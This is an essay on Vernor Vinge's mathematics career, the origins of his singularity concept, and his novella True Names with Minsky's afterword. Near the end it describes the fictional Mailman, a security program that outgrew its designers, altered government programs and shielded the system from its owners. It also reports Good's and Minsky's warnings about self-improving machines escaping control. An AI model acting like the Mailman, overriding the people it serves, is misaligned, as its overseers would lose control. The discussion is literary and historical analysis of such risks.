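# Vernor Vinge: mathematics professor, novelist and author of the 1993 singularity essay

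## Who was Vernor Vinge, and what did he do as a mathematics professor?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and science fiction writer. He taught at San Diego State University from 1972 to 2000, and his novels and novellas won five Hugo Awards, the annual prizes of the World Science Fiction Convention. Outside fiction, he is known mainly for one essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), which he first presented that March at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In the abstract, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

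Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence. He thought existing models of the future would no longer apply after that point, because the leading actors would be minds that people living before it cannot understand. Superhuman intelligence is an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in general, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. Either a machine or a person sufficiently altered by technology could qualify. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, Vinge said he had in mind beings smarter than humans in every way in which people consider themselves smart or creative.

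### Life and teaching

Vinge was born in Waukesha, Wisconsin, and his family later moved to East Lansing, Michigan. According to Artdaily's *Vernor Vinge innovative science fiction novelist dies at 79*, a reprint of his New York Times obituary, his father taught geography at Michigan State University, and his mother, also a geographer, wrote two books with her husband. Vinge's degrees were all in mathematics: a bachelor's from Michigan State in 1966, then a master's (1968) and a doctorate (1971) from the University of California, San Diego. The Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) wrongly describes the doctorate as one in computer science, which credits him with training in computing that he did not have.

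In 1962, as a high school senior, Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about connecting a brain directly to a computer's store of information. The magazine *Analog* published it in 1966, a year after his first published story, "Apartness", appeared in the British magazine *New Worlds*. "Bookworm, Run!" is about intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability through computers, networks and interfaces rather than building a separate artificial mind. Hafner (2001) reported in *A Scientist's Art*, a profile for the New York Times, that Vinge did not begin "playing with real computers" until the early 1970s, when he was already teaching.

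San Diego State hired Vinge to teach mathematics in 1972 and gave him tenure in 1977. Over those years his teaching shifted towards computer science, particularly operating systems, networks and distributed systems, in which many separate machines share a task. His article "Teaching FORTH on a VAX" reflects this teaching. It appeared in Forth Dimensions, a magazine about the programming language Forth (the VAX was a minicomputer common in universities). The 1993 essay and a 1995 conference paper still give his department as Mathematical Sciences, though San Diego State University now lists him as a professor emeritus of computer science.

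Vinge told Hafner that teaching networks and operating systems gave him a constant supply of story ideas, and that his novella *True Names* grew out of an exchange with a stranger over an early chat program. Teaching also took up much of his time, and for most of his career he wrote in the summers and over Christmas. He told Blaschke that he kept to an eight-day week during these periods, with five working days at five pages a day and a three-day weekend. In the obituary at Artdaily, John Carroll, a colleague in the computer science department and the executor of his estate, recalled that Vinge liked teaching and that students liked him, but that he could not keep doing everything.

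He retired in 2000 to write. He had hoped that four times as much time would yield four times as much writing, but by 2003 he admitted to some disappointment. He also worked with Global Business Network, a consultancy that used science fiction writers to help large companies think about possible futures. From 1972 to 1979 he was married to Joan Dennison, who won Hugos of her own as Joan D. Vinge. He died of Parkinson's disease in the La Jolla area of San Diego on 20 March 2024, aged 79.

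### The mathematics

Vinge's field was complex analysis, the study of functions whose inputs and outputs are complex numbers. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vernor S. Vinge* lists his thesis, "Solutions to Extremal Problems in E^p Spaces", with Stefan E. Warschawski as adviser. An analytic function has a derivative at every point of its region, and this means its behaviour at the edge largely determines its behaviour inside. For a region G, the space E^p(G) contains the analytic functions f for which the integral of |f|^p, along curves in G that close in on the boundary, stays below a fixed bound. Solving an extremal problem means finding the function in such a space that makes a chosen quantity, such as its value at one point, as large as possible while its overall size stays within a limit.

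Vinge's one research article in a mathematics journal is in a related area. *Approximation by Faber polynomials for a class of Jordan domains* (Lesley, Vinge and Warschawski, 1974) deals with approximating complicated analytic functions by polynomials. On a disc centred at zero, this can be done with a power series in 1, z, z² and so on. On a general Jordan domain, which is the inside of a closed curve that does not cross itself, Faber polynomials are the natural replacement for the powers of z. They are constructed from the conformal (angle-preserving) map Φ that carries the outside of the curve onto the outside of a disc. The nth Faber polynomial is the polynomial part of Φ(z)^n when it is expanded for large z. If the region is the unit disc, Φ(z) is z and the Faber polynomials are the ordinary powers. Researchers in this area usually study how quickly the error shrinks as terms are added,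 and how much this depends on the smoothness of the boundary.

None of this work concerns minds or forecasting, and there is little of it. Hafner cited the Faber paper and the Forth article as examples of his academic writing. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's own list, has nine essays and talks from 1983 to 2013, mostly about technology and intelligence, and one technical paper, from 1995. His known academic work is therefore a thesis, a joint journal article, a conference paper and a piece on teaching, though there may be a few more, since Hafner offered her two titles only as examples. Nothing on either list is research in artificial intelligence, and Vinge did not claim to be an AI researcher. Hafner wrote that he published no technical papers on networks or machine intelligence, but wrote science fiction about them. He was a teacher of mathematics and computing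 with a small research record, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project lists no doctoral students for him.

### Rocks on an asteroid, and a talk to the AI profession

In *Asteroid Satellites and Tidal Moraines* (1995), which he presented at a conference for users of the numerical software MATLAB, Vinge asked what happens to loose rock on an asteroid when another body passes close by without hitting it. The passing body pulls harder on a rock on the asteroid's near side than on the asteroid's centre. If that difference exceeds the asteroid's own weak gravity, the rock lifts off.

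He chose units in which the closest distance between the two centres, the combined mass and the gravitational constant all equal 1. With m for A's mass and a for its radius, the greatest upward acceleration on a rock is then

−m/a² + (1 − m) · (1/(1 − a)² − 1).

The first term is A's gravity holding the rock down, and the second is the tidal pull of B. Rocks rise only when the sum is positive. Under his assumptions that the bodies are rigid and spherical with negligible spin, it follows that a near miss that can lift rocks off A cannot lift any off B.

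Vinge then ran simulations and found that a rock could orbit its own asteroid, orbit the visitor, escape from both, or fall back to form a mound of debris that he named a tidal moraine. He also checked whether these outcomes were likely. For an asteroid one kilometre in radius, his examples of a rock orbiting its own asteroid and of a rock escaping needed an approach speed of about 90 metres per second, while the average collision speed in the main asteroid belt is about 5,000. A flyby of Mars was more promising, since an asteroid 37 kilometres in radius passing some 300 kilometres above the planet would lose rocks at about 3,400 metres per second. In the most realistic case he tried, asteroids 30 and 133 kilometres in radius met at 4,780 metres per second. No rock flew farther than about 12 metres, and a visible moraine would form only where rough ground caught the debris.

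One of the two spacecraft flybys of asteroids up to 1995 had discovered a small moon, and Vinge would have liked to find a mechanism that made such moons common. He concluded, with an "Alas", that his mechanism, like earlier proposals, needed slow encounters and produced many moons that would not last. Only the moraines remained a plausible outcome. The work is modest, as much a demonstration of MATLAB as a contribution to astronomy, and he called parts of his code inelegant. It is also careful, since he stated his assumptions openly and gave up the result he favoured when his calculations did not support it.

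In July 2010, Vinge gave an invited talk called "Species of Mind" at IAAI-10, the applied AI conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The biographical note introduced him as a science-fiction writer with five Hugos and a doctorate in mathematics, while Michael Thielscher, who spoke on general intelligence on the same programme, had over 100 refereed papers. In his abstract, Vinge began by observing that humans have long handed mental work to tools. Writing takes over part of memory, and money lets people compare very different things on one scale. He argued that recent versions of this habit were leading towards several kinds of superhuman intelligence.

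In the notes for the talk, Vinge (2010) sorted the possible routes to the Singularity into artificial intelligence, intelligence amplification, computer networks together with their human users, and "Digital Gaia", a world in which sensors and processors sit inside almost every object. The notes contain no experiment or new result, and for evidence he relied on other people's work, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's projections of computer power. For Digital Gaia, he recommended novels by the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder. He also wrote that "we" would achieve everything AI optimists had hoped for, then immediately corrected himself with "(I mean, you!)".

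### Works and awards

Most of Vinge's fiction is hard science fiction, in which the author tries to keep inventions consistent with known science and work out their consequences. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* applies the label to his best early stories, and he used it for what he normally liked to write. Besides the Hugos, he won several Prometheus Awards and a prize for lifetime achievement, according to the Libertarian Futurist Society's *RIP Vernor Vinge [UPDATED]* (2024).

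| Year | Work | Form | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | "Apartness" | short story | |
| 1966 | "Bookworm, Run!" | short story | |
| 1969 | *Grimm's World* | novel | |
| 1976 | *The Witling* | novel | |
| 1981 | *True Names* | novella | Prometheus Hall of Fame |
| 1983 | "First Word", in *Omni*, magazine | opinion piece | |
| 1984 | *The Peace War* | novel | Hugo finalist |
| 1986 | *Marooned in Realtime* | novel | Hugo finalist; Prometheus Award |
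| 1992 | *A Fire Upon the Deep* | novel | Hugo (1993, a tie with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*) |
| 1993 | *Technological Singularity* | essay | |
| 1999 | *A Deepness in the Sky* | novel | Hugo (2000); Prometheus Award |
| 2001 | "Fast Times at Fairmont High" | novella | Hugo (2002) |
| 2003 | "The Cookie Monster" | novella | Hugo (2004) |
| 2006 | *Rainbows End* | novel | Hugo (2007) |
| 2011 | *The Children of the Sky* | novel | |

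### Science or science fiction?

Vinge's own accounts rule out pure mathematics as the source of the Singularity idea but otherwise leave its origin unclear. He told Hafner that it came from his professional experience with computers and not from any research insight, though he acknowledged that science fiction had shaped his view of the world since childhood. When Blaschke later asked whether the concept owed more to science fiction or to mathematics, Vinge said he could not say which had influenced it more, and added that his mathematics gave him no special qualification for such conclusions.

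If Vinge's argument had a scientific origin, it should contain measured trends, a mechanism that scientists had already proposed, and a prediction that events could refute, and it should still hold with every story removed. It would also matter when Vinge read his scientific predecessors. He told Blaschke that he had "discovered" a paper from the 1960s in which the statistician I. J. Good set out the same ideas very clearly. If Vinge found it only after reaching those ideas himself, Good had them first but was not his source.

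If the idea began in fiction, it should appear in stories before it appears in any essay, and there should be signs that it first arose as a problem of plot. "Bookworm, Run!" is an obvious candidate for such evidence, as is Vinge's habit of citing stories where a scientist would cite papers. The notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) cite stories by Poul Anderson and by Vinge himself as the references for intelligence amplification.

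The possibility that the two cannot be separated is harder to test. Under the heading of a slow transition, the same notes list Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* beside nonfiction by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but this proves little, since a lecturer may cite a novel merely as an illustration. Better evidence would be an essential step in the essay's reasoning that started from real technology and that Vinge took while writing a story. His later comment on "Bookworm, Run!", which the Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog quotes, describes something close to this. He wrote that he had tried "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself falling into the abyss that writers face whenever they try to imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

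## Where did the idea come from before 1993?

### "Bookworm, Run!" and Campbell's refusal

The main character of "Bookworm, Run!" is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee. Government scientists have linked his brain to a computer's memory and accidentally connected that computer to the American government's main databank. Norman can now look up everything the government knows, as well as a good deal of fiction. He expects severe punishment if anyone finds out, so he escapes from the laboratory and heads for Canada, using a plan he has put together from the stories. His keepers' own security systems prevent them from disconnecting him. As Brown explains in *Gems From a Master of SF* (2024), a review of Vinge's collected stories, Norman does not realise that his enhanced intelligence becomes less reliable as he gets farther from the computer. Eventually he loses the link and becomes an ordinary animal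 again.

The ending matters more for Vinge's later thinking, because the story, which he wrote at school, already contains his case for inevitability. The officials resolve never to try the experiment on a person, since an amplified human might conquer the world. They then learn from the memories of captured Soviet agents that the Soviet Union has already amplified a dog and plans to do the same to one of its leaders. The Americans fear that they will have to follow. Vinge (1993) used the same reasoning as a serious forecast in his NASA essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against it would only make sure someone else got there first.

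The story lacks other parts of the later idea. By Brown's account, the link raises Norman only to human intelligence, and nothing in the plot involves an amplified mind designing a better one. Vinge told Blaschke that the ending mentions some of the consequences of a singularity without using the word. The story's subject was still unusual for its time. According to the Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog, earlier fiction about cyborgs dealt with stronger bodies or threats to a person's sense of identity, whereas Vinge tried to imagine what thinking better would be like.

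The obvious next story was about an amplified human, but Vinge could not sell one. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) relays the writer Ted Chiang's account that John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, turned down a Vinge story about a character with superhuman intelligence because Campbell thought no one could write such a story. According to the site, Vinge had proposed it as a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!". Campbell edited *Analog* until his death in 1971, so Vinge encountered the problem of writing about superhuman intelligence at least a decade before he had a name for it.

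A writer can describe a rocket without knowing how to build one, but a writer whose hero is cleverer than any human has to supply the hero's clever thoughts. This difference weakens the site author's argument that Campbell's reason was silly because his magazine had described space travel decades before NASA existed and atomic bombs before 1945. Campbell does not seem to have minded superior beings as long as the reader saw them from outside. In 1970 *Analog* ran Vinge's "Bomb Scare", about two of humanity's distant descendants, whose species has directed its own evolution for over 100,000 years. Vinge made them intelligible by writing them as naughty children, who are about to destroy a star, and with it the galaxy, when their mother turns up and demands to know what they are doing.

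### The 1982 panel

In 1981, Vinge published "True Names", a novella about hackers and an artificial mind. He told Blaschke that he first used the word "singularity" in his sense in 1982, on a panel at AAAI-82, the annual meeting of what was then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at Carnegie Mellon University.

He had already described the occasion in a January 2001 interview with *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. He said it occurred to him on the panel that things would become very different soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence. People would no longer provide the creative impetus, so the results would be in some sense unknowable to them.

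The fullest account is in Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, an interview from around the time of his last novel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011). Vinge remembered the AI researcher Marvin Minsky at the conference and the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan on the panel. He argued there that superhuman intelligence would differ in kind from earlier inventions, whose consequences nobody expected but people could understand once they arrived. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, someone could explain it to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

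Vinge was claiming more than that the future is hard to forecast. Twain could not have predicted the present in any detail, but he could follow an account of it, whereas Vinge thought that no account of the world after the Singularity would mean anything to people like us. That claim depends on whether humans would stand to a superhuman mind as the goldfish stands to us or as Twain does. Vinge assumed we would be like the goldfish, and his comparison illustrates this assumption without giving an independent reason to accept it. Someone who thinks that language and abstract reasoning let humans follow almost any explanation, given time, could reasonably conclude that we would be more like Twain.

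The evidence that the panel took place as Vinge described is decent, though all of it comes from him. The earliest of his three accounts came more than eighteen years after the event. He began the fullest one with "I think", and he told Blaschke the year was 1982, then moments later dated his concept to 1981. Still, the accounts agree on the main facts. He also had a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which he must have written in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists that column as the earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense, and its editors are still asking readers for an older one.

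Vinge told Lightspeed that the idea of superhuman artificial intelligence went back at least to the 1950s, and that the idea that it would be unintelligible was probably around as well. He thought the only thing he said on the panel that made a special difference was the term "singularity". He coined it at a research conference while sitting beside novelists, which makes it hard to assign the idea to either science or fiction.

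### The *Omni* column of January 1983

Vinge wrote a piece of about 900 words for "First Word", the opinion page of *Omni*, a popular magazine that printed science journalism alongside science fiction. He later listed it as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

Vinge started from the premise that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", he argued, and the world would pass far beyond human understanding. In the passage where he introduced the word, he went on to discuss its effect on novelists, rather than on governments, jobs or the survival of the species. He wrote that the singularity already troubled a number of science fiction writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. A writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between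 to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge gave no date in *Omni* beyond "soon", and the range of 2005 to 2030 came ten years later. The passage also doesn't mention the threat to human control, which occupies much of the 1993 essay. He worries instead that writers will lose their subject matter. This first appearance in print is consistent with the idea having begun as a problem of plot. Campbell had told the young Vinge that one particular story could not be written, and in *Omni* Vinge extended the difficulty to nearly every realistic story about the distant future.

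The column compares the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. In general relativity, the equations give infinite values at the centre, so the theory no longer describes what happens there. This comparison suggests that our theories will fail at the transition. When Vinge explained the image to Lightspeed, he mentioned a different property: an observer outside a black hole can learn only its mass, electric charge and spin. That suggests we will be badly placed to see what happens. In the 1993 essay Vinge kept the first comparison, calling the Singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". Both comparisons illustrate his conclusion but don't support it, because it rests on the premise about greater intelligence.

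Vinge used nuclear wars in his fiction long before he recommended the device. "Apartness" (1965) takes place after one has devastated the northern hemisphere, and "The Whirligig of Time" (1974) opens with another. Brown observes that in many of Vinge's stories a war or catastrophe has prevented the Singularity. But Brown also describes "Apartness" as an ironic look at what becomes of colonies when the colonial powers are gone, and that plot needs a war regardless of the Singularity. Vinge may well have been writing about wars before he saw them as a way to keep superhuman minds out of a story.

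The column appeared in January 1983. Vinge gave that year both in his bibliography and in the essay's list of sources, and Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, posted a scan of the page from the January 1983 issue. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* misdates the column to January 1993, two months before his NASA talk. That error leaves out ten years in which the idea circulated among science fiction readers before Vinge took it to NASA. Other writers had picked up the word well before 1993. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a story by Marc Stiegler, from *Analog* in April 1989, that explains the Singularity and credits it to "Vernor and Vinge".

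### The scientists Vinge quoted later

Vinge told *Locus* that when NASA asked him for a talk, in 1992 or 1993, he also tried to look at precursors. He therefore added the two scientific authorities he quotes at length in the essay, John von Neumann and I. J. Good, about a decade after he had named the idea. The quotations show that serious scientists had thought along similar lines, but they are much weaker evidence that his own idea had a scientific origin.

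Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician and a founder of modern computing. In 1958, after his death, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to him in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. He wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life as we know it could not continue. Vinge remarked that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but the sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, so the word may also be Ulam's.

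"Essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis, the field of Vinge's doctorate. The function 1/z has a relatively tame singularity at z = 0, since its size grows without limit from whichever direction z approaches. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity there. Its value grows without limit as z approaches 0 through the positive real numbers and shrinks towards 0 as z approaches through the negative ones. In any region around 0, however small, the function takes every complex value except 0, so even if you know that z is very close to 0, you know almost nothing about the function's value. This would be a good image for an unforeseeable future. Perhaps von Neumann or Ulam intended it, though "essential" may have been only an everyday adjective. Vinge knew the mathematics well enough to borrow the image, but the comparison he drew in *Omni* and recalled to Lightspeed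 was with black holes.

Vinge wrote that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect, which Vinge called the essence of the Singularity. Without superhuman intellect, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", citing the biologist Gunther Stent's book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), which predicts an end to progress. He was more generous in *Locus*, where he said that he and von Neumann agreed about the unknowable outcome but differed about the reason for it. Ulam's sentence mentions no machine minds, so Vinge's reading is fair, but one sentence about one conversation is thin evidence of what von Neumann had in mind.

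Good's paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), comes much closer to Vinge's idea. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

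By definition, a machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual also surpasses them at designing machines. The definition does not settle how anyone would build the first such machine, or how large each later improvement would be.

Vinge said that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good's condition about docility shows that he had seen this danger. Vinge had dealt with a similar idea in "Bookworm, Run!", where the experimental animal stops being a tool as soon as he is clever enough to plan an escape.

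Vinge's remark to Blaschke about having "discovered" Good's paper makes the question of Good's influence seem more settled than it is. Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, three years before the paper appeared, so the paper could not have influenced that story. But in the sources at the end of the 1993 essay, he asks for help tracing Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", the principle that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He had a "clear recollection" of hearing about the rule sometime in the 1960s. He evidently knew some of Good's thinking long before the *Omni* column, even if he had not yet encountered the argument about ultraintelligent machines.

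### The stories on his list

Vinge suggested in the essay that science fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the idea's concrete impact. Those who tried to write specific stories about what technology might do found "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their grandest fantasies millions of years ahead, he wrote, citing Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937). Stapledon probably influenced him, because Vinge told Blaschke that he liked grand, sweeping stories of that kind but found that they conflicted with his wish to write hard science fiction. The great powers that Stapledon could leave to remote ages now seemed to Vinge to be a few decades away, so even an interplanetary empire looked like something that only post-human beings would build.

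Two of the other stories date from around the time of Vinge's first attempt. He cited Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die", together with "Bookworm, Run!", for the old science fiction dream of connecting brains directly to computers. The magazine *If* printed Anderson's story in March 1962, the year Vinge wrote his. Vinge may have read it first, but we can't tell from the dates alone. *The End of Man?* is a novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, first published in 1966 and written under the name Olof Johannesson. It is a future history of computers and the society that comes to depend on them. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge cited it with Good's paper for the route through artificial intelligence.

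Greg Bear's "Blood Music" cannot have been a source for the *Omni* column, since *Analog* published it five months later, in June 1983. Vinge cited it in the essay to illustrate the speed of the change, because Bear had pictured the world transformed in a matter of hours. It was also one of four works he cited to show that recognition of the coming "cataclysm" had spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The others were Alfvén's book, "Bookworm, Run!" and the *Omni* column, so two of the four works he offered as evidence that other people were noticing were his own. He told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress mostly run into the idea independently. He could have made a better case for this with John W. Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", which he left out. In it, machines design successors superior to themselves, more than thirty years before Good's paper.

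## What did "True Names" say about artificial minds, and what did Marvin Minsky make of it?

Vinge got the idea for *True Names* from a chat with a stranger. According to Abbate's *True Risks?*, an essay on the novella's influence on computing, both of them were using invented names, and each was trying to work out who the other was. Vinge eventually gave up and signed off by joking that he was a personality simulator that would give itself away if it kept talking. Afterwards he realised that he had just lived a science fiction story. He wrote the novella between June 1979 and January 1980, more than two years before he first used the word "singularity" on the panel at Carnegie Mellon.

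### The Mailman

The hero of *True Names* (Vinge, 1981) is Roger Pollack, who writes interactive novels in northern California. Online he is Mr. Slippery, a member of a group of expert hackers called the Coven. They meet in the Other Plane, a shared virtual world of castles, swamps and spells. They hide their legal names even from one another, because anyone who learns a hacker's "true name" can blackmail him. Government agents have learned Pollack's, and they threaten to revoke his licence to use a computer, which would leave him almost unemployable, unless he helps them identify the Coven's strangest member.

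Nobody in the Coven has seen the Mailman. Anyone can type him a message on a teleprinter in a corner of the castle, and he replies an hour or a week later, sometimes with several thousand words. The agents believe he has been rewriting the programs the government uses to allocate resources and interpret its rules. They can directly check only the older departments' programs, and about thirty per cent of those show tampering.

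Another hacker, Erythrina, suspects that the delay comes from distance. She thinks the Mailman may be an alien agent in the asteroid belt, where a radio signal would take at least half an hour to reach him, and that he is taking over the Earth's computers ahead of an invasion. The delay should then vary as the planets move, so Erythrina supposes that he adds extra delay to hide the pattern. That should have made her more suspicious of the theory, because it now fits almost any long delay.

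Erythrina and Pollack take over more and more of the world's computers to hunt down the Mailman. They defeat his chief defender, a very fast program that lacks imagination, and scramble a huge mass of unintelligible code in the military network. Erythrina later explains that this code was the Mailman. About ten years earlier, a team at the US National Security Agency had tried to automate computer security by writing a small program to live inside a large system and gradually gain power and awareness, whatever mistakes its operators made. Managers cancelled the project, but Erythrina guesses that someone carelessly left a copy behind. It grew along with the networks and began protecting the system from everyone, including its owners.

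### Why he answers late

Pollack finds this hard to believe. He has met many simulators, and repetition eventually gives them all away. He thinks there is more to being a person than outward symptoms, and that a program that really was a person would need far too much data and processing to talk in real time. Erythrina replies that this rules out only real-time conversation. The Mailman needed hours of processing to sustain seconds of self-awareness.

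Vinge gives another figure that roughly fits. The Mailman's programs had been running for several years, but he had experienced only fifteen or twenty hours of human-type awareness. If "several" means three, he ran 1,300 to 1,800 times slower than a person, and a reply that took ten seconds of thought would arrive about four hours later. The very long replies are harder to explain, because a person might need an hour to write one, which would take the Mailman about two months. His faster, simpler programs must have done most of the writing.

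A live conversation tests both whether something has a mind and whether that mind can keep up. The Mailman fails only the second test. If thinking is a kind of computation, a slow machine with enough memory can go through the same steps as a fast one and reach the same thoughts later. In the novella, Vinge assumes without argument that thinking is computation. The Mailman is dangerous despite being slow, because he leaves everything that needs quick reactions to ordinary programs.

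Vinge returned to this possibility in the 1993 essay. He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-equivalent machines before hardware was as powerful as a human brain. He cited "True Names" for one "far-fetched" exception, that weaker hardware might be enough if people would settle for an artificial being "who was literally slow". He also considered the reverse case, a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster than ours, which he called weak superhumanity.

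Vinge started from a real chat program, worked out an idea in a story, and then used the idea in a forecast, citing the story. It is hard to separate the science from the fiction here, which supports the view that he mixed the two. But the example doesn't show that the Singularity itself came from the mixture, because the essay's main argument doesn't depend on the slow mind. Vinge immediately added that the software would probably take many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain.

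### Erythrina's second self

During the hunt, Pollack and Erythrina briefly become more than human. Data from a continent's computers pours into their minds and nearly overwhelms them, until Erythrina tells Pollack to use the processors as well as the inputs. The machines then filter the data for him, much as parts of the brain filter what the senses take in. His old self now seems to him like an insect wandering in a cathedral. They could rule the world, but Erythrina calculates that they would have to destroy at least four major cities to do it, and they give up their power.

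Ten weeks later, a friend in the Coven warns Pollack that something like the Mailman is still active and that its style reminds him of Erythrina. Pollack takes a gun to her address in Providence, Rhode Island. He finds that she is Debby Charteris, a frail old woman who has had a stroke and can no longer hold a train of thought. Online, she relies on software that keeps a thirty-second backup and reloads her short-term memory whenever her attention wanders. She has also adapted the Mailman's original program to accept any personality, and each time she enters the Other Plane she transfers a little more of herself into it. She expects to survive there when her body dies. She says she will be as slow as the Mailman at first, "till I design faster processors".

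That remark is as close as Vinge comes in the novella to Good's intelligence explosion. The Mailman never designs a better mind, and he gains power largely because people keep building bigger networks. Erythrina plans to improve the hardware she will run on, but Vinge doesn't explore what would happen next.

Because she moves across gradually, no single moment marks where one Erythrina stops and another begins, which makes it easier to believe that the program is really her. But the woman and the program also exist side by side, and only her own conviction supports her claim that both are "truly me." Pollack has little reason to be sure of her intentions either. She knows that the building's guards have taken his gun, she is feeding the listening agents a false conversation, and she admits to being everything he feared. He trusts her anyway, reflecting that every race's future "slavery or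 greatness" must at some point depend on the goodwill of one or two persons. He then imagines a time when everyone will have such power.

### Minsky's afterword

Marvin Minsky, who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote an afterword to the edition of the novella that Bluejay Books printed in November 1984. Abbate reports that he had already given a keynote speech about the story at a science fiction awards banquet, but she gives no source. She dates the afterword to 1983, while the revised text that Minsky later put online (Minsky 1984, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*) is dated 1 October 1984. He may have written a first draft in 1983.

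Minsky begins by pointing out that people constantly use things they don't understand. In his example, an architect invents a way of getting from one place to another that looks nothing like a door. With a rectangular frame, a knob at waist height or an EXIT sign added, every visitor would know how to use it, even though the decoration misrepresents how it works. Icons on a computer screen do the same job. In the printed version, Minsky gives the example of the agent who watches Pollack online, whom Pollack sees as a frog.

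Magic has this function throughout the novella. Pollack reaches the Coven's castle along a row of stones through a swamp, and each correct step moves him to the next computer network without his having to think about the technical details. The electrodes on his scalp carry less data than an ordinary video signal, so his imagination supplies the cold air and damp boots, just as a reader can picture a whole scene from a few dozen words. Erythrina argues that magic suits the mind better than talk of files and protocols. Pollack thinks people also use it because it is a lot of fun.

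Minsky's main claim is that conscious thought relates to the rest of the mind as Pollack does to the network. His example is turning while walking. People first tip their bodies, start to fall towards the inside of the turn, and catch themselves on the next step. This takes hundreds of muscles, bones and joints, but the conscious mind contributes only something like "Go that way!" He thinks the same is true of thinking, since people who have solved a hard problem can usually report only that the answer occurred to them. In his view, consciousness is the part of the mind that specialises in using the other parts, and it reaches them only through simple symbols, much as a sorcerer uses spells.

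He also explains why the conscious mind can't simply observe how the rest of the mind works. He thinks the brain contains perhaps a hundred kinds of computer, each with its own way of representing things. Translating between human languages is hard because words have so many meanings, but a translator can usually find something that corresponds. Two very simple systems may have so few meanings that nothing in one matches anything in the other. One part of the mind can therefore start another part but has no access to how it works. Biofeedback, which lets people see or hear signals from their own bodies, may help someone learn more quickly to use an injured limb, but Minsky observes that they gain this control without coming to understand their nerves.

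These examples are good evidence that introspection misses most of what the mind does. They are weaker evidence that the conscious mind works through symbols in particular, because Minsky describes no experiment that could distinguish a symbol from any other simple signal that starts a process.

In the printed afterword, Minsky also discusses Erythrina's plan to live on in the network. He asks whether a copy of her would be an extension of the person or a new "person-thing" that merely resembles her. He answers that a simulated life could be much like an ordinary one, since people are already processes running inside machines. To readers who object that they don't feel like machines, he replies that if they aren't machines, they can't know how a machine feels, and if they are, they have no reason to think they could tell. This is a good reply to the objection, but it gives no reason to think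 that the mind is a machine. He also leaves his original question unanswered, because the copy could have a life as rich as Erythrina's and still be somebody else.

### Agreements and differences

Vinge and Minsky both expected programmers to stop writing step-by-step instructions. Erythrina recalls persuading a missile-defence project to abandon them, because the work would otherwise have taken "a thousand years and a couple of wars". Minsky goes further and predicts that people will express what they want through gestures and examples, and that intelligent programs will then write the code.

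Minsky thought this would be dangerous. He argued that people often don't know what they want, and that a servant who is free to choose the means may misunderstand the goal, as in the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He saw the greatest risk in programs that pursue goals and make themselves more powerful. "The slightest accident of careless design" could lead such machines to put their own goals ahead of ours. *History of AI Risk Thought* counts this among the early warnings about AI, and compares it with later work on how a machine could infer what people would want if they understood their own wishes better.

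Minsky offers the Mailman as an example of a machine with "motives of its very own", but Vinge has Erythrina say that the Mailman was only protecting the system, as his designers had made him to do. He is therefore a better example of the servant who misunderstands the goal. This is arguably more worrying than Minsky's description suggests, because the designers lost control of the Mailman without making him rebellious.

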